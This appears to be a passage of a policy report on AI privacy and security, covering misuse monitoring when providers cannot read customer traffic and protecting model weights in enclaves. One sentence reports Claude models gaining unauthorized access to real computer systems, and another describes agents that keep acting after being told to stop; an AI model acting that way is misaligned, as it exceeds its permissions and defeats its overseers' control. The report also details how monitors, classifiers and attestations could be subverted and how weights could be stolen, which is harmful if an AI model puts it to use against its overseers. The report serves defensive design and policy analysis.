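They also object that the assessment covers software but excludes hardware. A French-owned data center could reach level 4 with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, and the hospital would still depend on US companies for attestation keys and firmware. Future chips would also need to clear US export controls, although servers already in Frankfurt would keep running if deliveries stopped. The exclusion is understandable, since a rule against US chips would probably leave no operator able to run a large model. But even at the strictest level, a US order could still reach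 the chip maker.

Ownership rules and enclaves work better together than separately. A European operator running the model in an enclave would be hard for a US court to command, and the operator's own staff would have trouble reading the letters. The hospital would still need a model to run there, so either a US developer would have to entrust its weights to that operator, or the hospital would have to choose a model whose weights anyone can download.

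## Monitoring for misuse when the provider cannot read the traffic

Premise 7 is that the provider's safety monitoring does not reopen access to the letters. The hospital wants nobody at the AI company to read its traffic. The AI company wants to notice when somebody uses its model to prepare a cyberattack, find out what happened and, if necessary, close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that some of the most serious misuse can be detected only by looking across many sessions or accounts. A quick automatic check of each request, which would otherwise satisfy both the hospital and the AI company, would miss this misuse, so a monitor has to keep some record of past traffic.

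Between June and November 2026, the two companies announced four ways of handling this. Three mainly determine where the records are stored and who may look at them. Only the fourth, which OpenAI is testing with a few customers, is known to use confidential computing.

### Misuse by people and misbehavior by agents

Monitoring a model's users for misuse means looking for evidence of a harmful purpose. A single request may reveal that purpose, but often each request looks innocent. In an example Axios quotes from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question as part of routine work. The monitor can flag a possible attack only if it can link both questions to the same person and still has some record of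 the first when the second arrives.

Linking conversations to detect misuse conflicts with users' anonymity as well as the secrecy of the text. A monitor needs to know which requests come from the same person, but WhatsApp's relay and anonymous credentials hide this to protect users. A provider can, at least in principle, keep the text secret and still monitor patterns across sessions, but not if it also makes the sessions unlinkable.

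Sometimes the account's owner has done nothing wrong. Some of the attempted misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In these cases, the evidence is a change in the account's behavior. If the hospital's account has summarized letters for a year and one night starts writing attack software, something is wrong, but a monitor can detect the change only if it has a record of the account's normal use.

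An agent can misbehave without anyone intending harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The evidence in such cases is a mismatch between what the agent was supposed to do and what it did. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. To detect this, a monitor needs the instructions, the agent's actions and their order, sometimes over a long task, but may not need other customers' data.

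Agents also leave traces outside the conversation. If the hospital's agent opened the files of patients it had no reason to look up, the hospital's own records system would show it. The hospital can do much of this monitoring itself, and it has a strong reason to because it would be the victim. Alerts sent to the customer should therefore work much better against misbehaving agents and stolen accounts than against a customer who is deliberately misusing the model and has no reason to act on them.

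### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's first answer was to require that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be kept for at least 30 days. The requirement took effect on June 9, 2026, and applies on every platform that offers these models, including cloud companies' platforms, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic keeps data longer if it is part of a safety investigation or if the law requires it. Zero data retention is unavailable in any workspace that can use one of these models, though eligible customers can still have it for older models.

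In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it accepted that risk, but this doesn't show that the data has to be stored for 30 days. In its later explanation, Anthropic says only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time".

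The rule makes premise 7 false for the hospital. Anthropic would hold a month of discharge letters that it could monitor and review, and a disclosure order could require it to hand over all of them. Running the model in an enclave would not help, because the retained copies would be outside it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already had automated safety checks for customers with zero data retention, but these looked at each interaction separately. On August 19, 2026, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting its staff read them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by an AI consultancy, summarizes OpenAI's instructions for customers. Combined with OpenAI's announcement, it gives these steps:

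1. A safety classifier, a program that sorts text into categories of risk, flags an interaction, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to storage in the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft account.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
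4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

OpenAI keeps its promise of zero retention, but the hospital now has to store some letters for 30 days. Convective notes that most compliance teams would not expect this. The hospital already has the originals, so one more copy may not matter much, but the hospital's rules on access and deletion have to cover it. The copy also stays under US jurisdiction because a US cloud company stores it.

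OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI itself stores the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls. It says its staff have no copy of those keys, "so they cannot access the underlying content". That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI's automated systems need readable text to analyze, and OpenAI decides what those systems do with it. As with other customer-managed keys, the design should stop a curious employee but offers much less protection against the company or a court order.

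According to Convective, OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on September 22. It has also published the technical white paper it promised in August. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed three arrangements for customers that had previously had stricter limits on retention:

- **Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing.** The customer provides the storage.
- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. No person reviews it "unless required by applicable law".
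- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers and use one of the last two arrangements instead. It must notify the customer in writing, and may impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These limits are meaningful but contractual. The exception for legal requirements also suggests that, under Private Retention, OpenAI could give a person access if a court ordered it to.

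The hospital's contract could therefore start with no human review and later allow it for one model, without any change to the hospital's software. If the hospital objected, it could stop using that model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced its own alternative to the 30-day rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with the model Fable 5.1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of a banking security group, whose members wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

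The customer can store the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Any flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them, and the design requires no review by Anthropic's employees.

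Anthropic offers customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, and the hospital would have to turn on all of them. If it chose only customer storage, for example, it would not have the fully automated review that keeps Anthropic's human reviewers out.

One customer quoted in the announcement says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". That description is accurate, but Anthropic's role in detection is also the arrangement's weak point. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement where the analysis runs. It says customers may have to pay their cloud company for "data egress", meaning data that leaves the account, so at least some records probably go elsewhere for analysis. If they go to ordinary servers,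 whoever controls those servers can read them.

The new system has not replaced the old rule for everyone. Anthropic planned to make it broadly available in the fall but does not seem to have announced that it did. The sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying does not guarantee access. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which already covers November's Fable 5.2, still requires 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception. A hospital should therefore get its exception in writing before it sends any letters.

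Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up a measure it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that established companies in regulated industries posed little risk, which seems reasonable. But the decision suggests that customers with enough buying power can negotiate over monitoring.

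### OpenAI's Private Inference

Private Inference is the first of the four designs to change who can read a letter while the model processes it. OpenAI introduced it at a developer event on September 29, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts and responses in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has not set a date.

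凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the product is in alpha and has no published price. The product is one of two parts of a business offering called Private Intelligence, and the other is zero data retention with Private Safety Processing.

The connection between the two parts matters most for premise 7. Suppose a letter arrives encrypted, the model summarizes it in an enclave, and a sampling rule then selects it for safety analysis. If the analysis also runs in an enclave whose code the hospital can check, the letter may never be readable outside an enclave. If it runs on an ordinary server, the monitoring restores the access that the enclave had prevented. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 reports which option OpenAI has chosen, so a customer in the test should ask about this first.

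### Where each design leaves the letters

The table compares the four designs as the companies have described them. For Private Safety Processing, it shows the version with zero data retention.

| Question | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the records? | With Anthropic | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | Same as Private Safety Processing, if used together |
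| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic must be able to decrypt | The customer can require its own key as well as OpenAI's | The customer, if it chooses this | Not stated in the reports |
| Where does the analysis run? | On systems that Anthropic controls | On automated systems, with no enclave mentioned in the announcement | On automated systems that Anthropic operates | The model runs in an enclave, but the reports don't say where the safety analysis runs |
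| Who receives the alert? | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity | The customer | Same as Private Safety Processing, if used together |
| Who can act on it? | Anthropic | The customer and OpenAI | The customer, with no enforcement by Anthropic described | Same as Private Safety Processing, if used together |
| Is it confidential computing? | No | Not as announced | Not as announced | Yes, for running the model |

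Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are storage arrangements that still need a trusted analyzer. They are much better for the hospital than the 30-day rule, because a thief who broke into the AI company's archives would not find the letters, and employees would have no routine access to them. But the company still controls the program that analyzes the letters, and neither design hides a letter while the model is first processing it. If the hospital needs to keep the letters from the company itself, or from a state that can compel it, neither design satisfies premise 7.

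### The exception for images of child abuse

All of OpenAI's arrangements have one exception that allows human review, for possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files for it as soon as a customer submits them. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention or Private Retention.

US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind when they learn of it, but not to search for it. The scan is therefore voluntary, though few people would want a large provider to stop it. It affects few of the hospital's discharge letters because most contain only text. But if the hospital also used the model to describe clinical photographs, a pediatric ward might submit pictures of children's injuries or skin conditions. A false match would put a patient's photograph in front of OpenAI's reviewers.

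An alert that contains only a category isn't enough for this exception, because the reviewer needs the image. The approved code must therefore be able to send a complete image out of the enclave when the classifier flags it. The hospital can accept that, but it should know that the code can do this, because a change to the classifier could cause more images to be sent out. A hospital that needs only text summaries could insist on an enclave version that doesn't accept images.

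### Putting the classifier inside the enclave

Monitoring would restore the least access to the traffic if the analyzer itself ran in an enclave. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI conference talk, Tetali argues that providers don't have to choose between safety and privacy, because technologies such as confidential computing and remote attestation can support both.

For a single customer, such a system could use the same steps as attested key release. The classifier would run alongside the model, and the measurement would cover both. After each letter, the enclave would encrypt a record under a key that the key service releases only to an approved analyzer, then store the record outside the enclave. The analyzer, in its own enclave, would fetch the past month's records, decrypt them in protected memory and look for patterns. The only output to leave the analyzer's enclave would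 be an alert in a fixed format.

Even if the AI company kept the classifier secret, the hospital could check part of this by inspecting the surrounding code to confirm that it lets out only a category and a severity. That code could be short enough for an outsider to read carefully.

Detecting a pattern across several customers would be harder because the analyzer would need records from all of them, so each would have to let the same enclave decrypt its data. A hospital might reasonably refuse to put its letters in the same memory as another customer's traffic, especially since Shi and colleagues showed that a flaw in a serving program could mix up two users' data. The enclaves could instead share only short descriptions of suspicious activity, which would expose less data but also give the analyzer less evidence.

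An enclave for the analyzer would have the same weaknesses as the one for the model. Frequent releases might be a bigger problem, because providers probably need to update safety classifiers often as they learn about new kinds of misuse.

### A signature before the model runs

Anthropic mentions a different use of a classifier in its research on trusted loaders, the small programs that control accelerators. The loader might require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model. Anthropic gives no design and says only that such safeguards may become necessary as models grow more capable.

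The classifier could read each request and sign a hash of it if it found no problem. The loader would recompute the hash, check the signature, and refuse to start without a valid one. The check would apply even to an employee or intruder who controlled the rest of the serving software, because only the loader can use the model's weights.

Having the classifier refuse requests has a large advantage for privacy. A refused request produces no answer, so the provider doesn't need to keep a record or send an alert to prevent the harm. If the classifier makes a mistake, a doctor who wanted a letter summarized gets an error message, and nobody outside the hospital has to read the letter. If a state ordered the provider to make the classifier stricter, the immediate result would be more refusals rather than disclosure.

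But the signature would be issued before the model had answered the request, and a classifier that looks only at the current request would miss patterns like the one in Houze's example. For an agent, a single signature at the start would not cover what the agent did an hour later, so the loader would have to request a new signature at each step, with the earlier steps available to the classifier. The classifier would also have to read the request unencrypted, so it too would need to run in a protected environment. A signature requirement could replace some monitoring of single requests, but not the monitoring across sessions that led Anthropic to adopt its 30-day rule.

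### What an alert gives away

An objection to all of these designs is that the alert itself discloses something. How much depends on its format. If the provider can receive any of 16 categories at any of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most six bits of information. A three-kilobyte discharge letter contains 24,000 bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from its alert.

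Six bits can still reveal sensitive information. If one category were self-harm, an alert from the psychiatric ward's account would suggest why a patient was there. If the categories covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons, an alert would reveal much less about an ordinary letter. The time of the alert would reveal more, particularly to somebody who already knows when a certain patient left the hospital.

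Alerts may also leave Europe even if the letters stay there. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this does not cover "system data", which includes metadata and usage data without customer content. An alert that contained only a category could well fall under that definition. OpenAI's ordinary abuse-monitoring logs can also include classifier outputs, and under zero data retention OpenAI promises only to exclude customer content from those logs. The hospital should ask whether the classifier's outputs count as customer content.

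The enclave could reduce the leak by reporting weekly totals for minor categories and sending an immediate alert only for the most serious ones. The provider would learn about lesser problems later, which seems acceptable when the customer receives the full alert at once.

### If a state wanted the classifier to look for something else

A classifier scans every letter and can send an alert about it, so a state might order the provider to change what the classifier detects. The most damaging change would need only the existing alerts to get information out of the enclave, because one bit per letter is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the letter mentions a particular patient. The surrounding code could still limit each alert to a category and a severity, and these alerts would look like any others.

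*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse-monitoring systems, along with hardware makers and network operators, among the things that users of private AI clouds still have to trust.

The hospital would probably not detect such a change by checking the software in Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as announced, because neither company describes an attestation for its analyzer. It might notice strange alerts, since both designs send alerts to the customer. But a modification order could also require the company to hide certain alerts from the customer.

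If the classifier ran in an enclave, a new version would appear in the release log, but the log entry would be less useful than it is for ordinary software. A classifier is usually a model, and nobody can reliably tell from its weights everything it reacts to, so a version that also detected one patient's name might look like a routine update.

Three rules in the surrounding code would limit the damage. The enclave could send the hospital a copy of every alert it sends to the provider, so that no alert could be secret. It could also cap the number of alerts per day, making it impractical to search a large archive. And it could report only patterns across several letters, so that one letter could not trigger an alert. The last rule would weaken the monitoring, because a single request can sometimes be dangerous enough to report. The first two have very little downside. The hospital could check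 all three without understanding the classifier.

These protections are probably enough against a broad change, such as an order to flag every letter about a certain disease, because the hospital would see many odd alerts. They are weaker against a search for one person, because a single alert about that person's letter would reveal what the state wanted to know, and the hospital would see that alert at the same time as the provider.

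### When the customer is the suspect

Both companies' newer designs rely on customers to investigate themselves. This works well if the suspect is an employee or a thief with stolen credentials, because the customer's security team wants to catch them. Banks and hospitals have long monitored their own staff, and Anthropic says customers in regulated industries wanted their own people to review flags because those people are already trained and cleared to see the data.

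Sending flags to the customer works badly if the people who run the organization are misusing the model, because they would receive the evidence against themselves. OpenAI partly addresses this because it also receives the category and severity, and can act against the account without the customer's agreement. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". It doesn't say whether Anthropic also learns of them or what happens if the customer does nothing.

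The companies reduce this risk by choosing who gets the private version. OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention individually, and Anthropic checks whether organizations are eligible for its new safeguards. A public hospital with known managers and a regulator is a much safer candidate than a new company. This policy seems sensible, but it limits strong privacy to organizations that can prove who they are. A small clinic or a single doctor may have equally sensitive letters and find it harder to qualify.

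Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), described the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in August as a disagreement over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's September announcement moved it much closer to OpenAI's position, and possibly beyond it on who receives the alert.

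The customer also takes on work that the provider used to do. Gogia argued that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it, and that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. Large banks can handle this, but a hospital with a four-person IT department may receive an alert at night and have nobody who knows how to assess it.

### Appeals when nobody can see the evidence

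Most alerts about a hospital would probably be false because real misuse there is rare. Suppose the hospital sends 200,000 letters a year and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, or 20 a year. If somebody misused the account once in ten years, there would be 200 false alerts for each true one. A hospital may also write about poisons and dangerous infections more often than other customers do, which could raise the number of false alerts.

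Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read the letter and see that it concerned a patient with food poisoning. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity, so they could suspend the hospital's account without being able to check whether the alert was correct. The hospital bought the private version to avoid sharing such letters, but it may have to share this one to prove its case if it appeals.

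OpenAI leaves that choice to the customer, which is better than automatic disclosure. The hospital could remove the patient's name and most of the details before sharing an extract. It could also ask for a contract under which an alert leads to a phone call and a deadline instead of an immediate suspension. But if the alert concerned a serious attack in progress, the provider would have good reason not to wait.

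Anthropic's design avoids part of this problem by having the customer's own staff review alerts first. An honest customer's staff can read the complete letter and clear a false alert in minutes without disclosing anything. But relying on the customer's staff also makes the review weak against a dishonest customer.

### What the companies have not measured in public

The companies' announcements don't show how much these designs reduce safety. Neither OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's description of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives a detection rate or a false-alert rate. Both companies argue that looking across sessions catches misuse that checking single requests misses, and Houze's example makes this plausible. But one example doesn't show how often such misuse occurs, or whether a monitor needs 30 days of records instead of seven.

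It is also unclear how much human reviewers at the provider contribute. Anthropic says they still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alerts. The customer's staff can do this for their own organization, but they don't see attacks on other customers. An Anthropic analyst who had investigated a trick at three banks might recognize it at a hospital whose IT staff had never seen it. This view across customers is probably the strongest argument for letting the provider see some content, and the companies could test it.

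The companies could hire a red team, a group that imitates attackers, to plant misuse among realistic conversations that contain no real customer data. They could then compare full human access, automated analysis with customer review, and an in-enclave classifier on the same traffic. They would need to publish only the share of cases each arrangement caught, the number of false alerts and the time it took somebody to respond, not the attacks or the classifiers' details. The results should separate dishonest customers, stolen accounts and misbehaving agents, because an average could hide a design's failure on one of them.

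## Protecting model weights on other people's hardware

Suppose the hospital asks the AI company to install the model in the hospital's own server room. The letters would stay in the building, but the AI company would have to put its weights on hardware it doesn't control. It would then need to protect them from anyone who could steal them, including the hospital, the technicians who maintain its servers and the German state. An AI company has the same problem when it rents machines in a country whose government it distrusts.

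The argument for relying on an enclave would then run as follows:

1. The operator cannot read weights inside an enclave.
2. The model owner can check what code runs there.
3. Only the model owner can cause decryption.
4. All this holds even against someone who keeps the hardware for years.
5. Nobody can make the operator hand over weights that it cannot read.
6. Nobody can make the model owner release the key or weaken the software.
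7. Ordinary use of the model does not give the weights away.

Therefore the weights are out of reach of the operator, the customer and the state where the machine stands.

The legal premises look stronger here than they did for the letters. A German court could order the hospital to hand over its server, but the disks would contain only encrypted weights. An order to release the key would have to go to the AI company, which can keep the key and the staff who control it outside Germany. Premise 4 looks weaker, because the server is in a room owned by the hospital, the party the AI company distrusts.

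### One theft is enough

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, and the AI company can't replace them as it would a password. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) points out that a thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it.

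Every installation also contains the same model weights, so if the AI company supplies 50 hospitals, the model's security depends on the least careful one. An attacker who tampers with one server can read only the letters that reach it, but can steal the whole model.

The host may also keep the hardware for years, long enough for researchers to publish new attacks on that generation of chips. Even someone who copies only the encrypted files can store them until a key leaks or the encryption fails, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later".

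### Limiting what can leave

Weights are easier to protect than letters in one respect, because they never need to leave the enclave, while a summary of a letter has to leave to be useful. The model owner can therefore cap outgoing data at a rate that is ample for text but far too slow for copying the model.

RAND suggests a hardware limit on output of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second for the whole protected site. A popular chatbot would easily exceed this, but a hospital that summarizes 200,000 letters a year, at about a kilobyte per summary, would need only 0.2 gigabytes.

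RAND warns that a thief may not need the full terabyte. A compressed copy with four bits per weight can still perform well, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the compressed copy is about 63 gigabytes. With a cap of 2 gigabytes a year, ten times what the hospital needs, a thief would need 31 years to copy that much, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

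Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits seem unlikely to interfere much with a single hospital's text summaries. Enforcing them is harder, because RAND's proposal includes measures such as low-bandwidth cables, and here the hospital owns the cables. The AI company would have to build the limit into sealed equipment that it supplied. Even then, a cap on the network connection wouldn't stop someone from reading the memory directly with a probe.

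### Delivering the weights

The usual procedure has five steps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe most of them in their reference design, and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds details of the attestation:

1. **Encrypt.** The model owner encrypts the weights and architecture on its own premises, using envelope encryption.
2. **Store.** The owner sends the encrypted files to cloud storage or to the hospital's disks, which can be less secure than the enclave.
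3. **Attest.** When the server starts, software in the confidential VM collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU. A verification service compares them with approved measurements, sometimes with help from Intel's or Nvidia's own service.
4. **Release the key.** If the reports match, the key service sends the enclave the data key, as it would for stored letters.
5. **Load.** The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

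Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting anything confidential in the loader, because the host can reverse-engineer it. A well-designed loader would work for many models and might rarely need to change.

The enclave needs the key only when it loads the model, whereas letters arrive all day. For particularly risky models, the paper therefore suggests keeping the key service offline except during loading. Unexpected requests for the key would then fail, and the owner could review each expected one.

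The procedure protects only the copies that go through it. The model owner may still have readable weights on the machines that trained the model, or in an old backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose destroying those copies after encryption, or training the model inside an enclave from the start.

### Three places for the key service

The key service can run in a cloud company's system, on the model owner's own machine, or inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare these options for a model that runs in the cloud:

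| Location | Advantage | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host cloud company's key service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, often with built-in support for attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the account | The owner has to trust the company that also holds the encrypted weights |
| The model owner's own machine | The host cannot edit the key policy | The owner's staff, or an intruder in the owner's systems | Building the service, checking attestations correctly and securing the connection |
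| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Anyone who breaks the enclave | Keeping the key when the enclave restarts |

The cloud option is safer when the model runs at the hospital. The cloud company would then run the key service but not necessarily have the weights, and the hospital would have the encrypted weights but not the key. Either could still betray the AI company, but only with the other's help or by stealing what it lacks.

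RAND's strictest security levels effectively require the key to stay in the enclave. This makes sense if the enclave can resist physical attack, which RAND also requires. With today's chips, following this rule would leave the key permanently in a machine that the suspected thief controls. For a server at the hospital, it is probably better to keep the key on the model owner's own machine, because the owner can then refuse to release it if the server disappears or its firmware becomes unsafe.

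Even with the server in its own building, the hospital would not control whether the model runs, because the AI company can refuse to release the keys. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could forbid the company from releasing keys abroad, and the server might then fail to load the model after its next restart.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

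At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing where it is available and sets three conditions for the enclave:

- It includes protection against physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
- It runs only audited, signed code, which can output the model's responses but not the weights or the key.

SL5 goes further in that production weights would normally stay inside specialized devices that can run or fine-tune the model but have no function for exporting it. Hardware would enforce this restriction, and a tamperproof case would protect each device. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

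Current hardware does not meet even the first SL4 condition. In 2024, RAND found that GPU enclaves had no protection against physical attacks. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial threat models still excluded such attacks. They also criticize Nvidia's Blackwell chips for relying on the CPU's enclave to isolate GPU memory and verify code. That reliance is a weakness because researchers have broken CPU enclaves with cheap devices. Nvidia's newer Rubin platform encrypts the links across a full rack, but this does not make the chips tamperproof.

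The draft standard comes from a nonprofit task force that wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. It would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, in buildings like those governments use for secret intelligence. It is mainly for AI companies protecting models they use for their own research. An ordinary hospital server room falls far short of these requirements, so a company that thinks its model is dangerous enough to need SL5 should not install it there.

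### What researchers have recovered

Several studies have obtained information about weights from GPUs or from other hardware outside an enclave:

- **Shared memory.** In *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker sharing a GPU with the victim read model weights from its memory. The researchers used them to identify which of four model families the victim was running, even when someone had fine-tuned the model. They left the recovery of a working copy to future research.
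- **Radio emissions.** *Kraken* (2026) detected signals related to a language model's weights at a distance from a consumer graphics card. This was a proof of concept, not the theft of a complete model.
- **Disguised weights.** Some designs leave the GPU outside the enclave and disguise the weights mathematically before sending them there. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) found that changing the disguise more often can make the weights easier to recover.

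The GPU experiments don't show that Nvidia's confidential mode leaks weights. *GPUBreach* required sharing a GPU with the victim, which the AI company could prevent by giving its model the whole GPU. *Kraken* used a card meant for ordinary computers. According to the study of disguised weights, confidential GPUs can reduce what is exposed, which is a reason to prefer them.

*CloakLM* (2026) proposes breaking up and shuffling the blocks of GPU memory that hold model weights, to complement confidential computing rather than replace it. Serving programs usually keep weights in large, continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order, which helps anyone who gains access to that memory.

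A thief at the hospital might use a forged CPU attestation, like those TEE.fail demonstrated, to get the key to the whole model from the key service without reading the GPU's memory. The AI company should therefore release keys only to chips whose identifiers it recorded before delivery, though this would not stop tampering with the hospital's own server.

People can also learn about the model from its answers. *SecureInfer* (2025) cites earlier work in which people learned details of a model's architecture just by querying it. With enough answers, a customer could also train an imitation. AI companies monitor their traffic for such attempts, but they couldn't do this if the model ran privately at the hospital. A query limit enforced inside the enclave would slow an imitator down, so premise 7 is a matter of degree.

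### Deployments and announcements

Nvidia has published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' premises. The model provider controls the encrypted model and its keys, while the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system logs. The document describes the design in detail but does not show that any AI company has used it for its best model.

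The evidence for actual deployments is thinner:

| Arrangement | What the companies have stated | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini on Dell servers | Available in preview since May 2026, on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode | How many customers use it, and for what |
| SpaceXAI's Grok on Dell servers | Announced in May, and now listed by Nvidia as a use of confidential mode | Whether a customer is running it |
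| Deepgram's voice models | Weights and audio stay encrypted in memory on regulated customers' premises | Which customers use it |
| Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal | Launched on October 21, 2026, for AI developers using other companies' dedicated servers | Which developers use it |
| OpenAI's country partnerships | General security commitments | How OpenAI protects the weights technically |

In May, Nvidia wrote that SpaceXAI "will" bring its latest models to Dell's systems, and DataCentreNews UK reported that the companies would offer Grok either fully on customers' premises or in a hybrid form. By December, Nvidia wrote on its product page that Dell and SpaceXAI "use" confidential computing to protect weights and customers' data. It named no customer there, so the change from "will" to "use" is weak evidence that Grok's weights are running in any company's server room.

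Google's preview is better documented. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* says the system uses attestation and supports the latest Gemini models. But Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* describes them as Gemini 3 Flash models, Google's faster, cheaper line. If so, Google may not be putting its most valuable weights at risk.

ServeTheHome, a technology site, also listed OpenAI among the developers that had announced they would make frontier models available on customers' premises, and asked where Anthropic was. In Nvidia's more modest account of the same event, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, would connect to customers' data on Dell systems, and OpenAI and Dell would explore further links. That doesn't require OpenAI's weights to leave its own infrastructure.

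Confidential Bare Metal is for cases where the AI developer controls the server but doesn't trust the company that owns the building. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it covers dedicated servers at cloud companies and in businesses' own data centers. It could help an AI company expand abroad without having to trust every local operator, though the operators would still have physical access to the servers.

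OpenAI has published its approach to security for foreign deployments under OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments. It promises "hardware-backed security" and strong encryption, and says it will approve everyone with access to its models. It also says it will assess the risks before each deployment, because some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. That is sensible, since no enclave can make every location safe. But the document doesn't say whether weights will run in enclaves, where the keys will be or what happens if a partner government seizes the machines.

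### Who may read the code

The hospital wants to inspect the enclave's software in case it copies letters, and the AI company wants to be sure the same software can't copy weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties must therefore be able to audit the source code, and each also needs evidence that the running program matches it.

In their design, the two interests are compatible because the secrets are in the weights, not the program. Nvidia instead promises that, under its reference architecture, the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". A provider may want to keep the code secret because code written to run a model quickly can reveal the model's architecture. But then the hospital can't check what the code does with its letters.

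Because the hospital has the server in its own building, it can also block the server's network connections, so that code designed to copy letters has nowhere to send them. The encrypted connection to the key service could still carry letters out, because the hospital can't see what it contains. The hospital could therefore allow that connection only while the model loads, before any letters arrive. This would also suit an AI company that wants to keep its key service mostly offline.

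The main danger for the AI company is that a dishonest customer could send a prompt that exploits a flaw in the serving software and makes it release the weights. Serving programs are so large that there are probably more flaws to find. A small public program could reduce the risk by controlling everything that enters or leaves the enclave, while the private code runs behind it with no outside connection of its own. The hospital could audit the small program to check that it doesn't leak letters, and the AI company could use it to limit leaks of weights.

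### Running an open-weight model instead

The hospital could avoid most of this by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. No company would need to protect its weights from the hospital, and no AI company or cloud company would handle the letters. The hospital would not need an attestation to show which software was running, because it would have installed the software itself.

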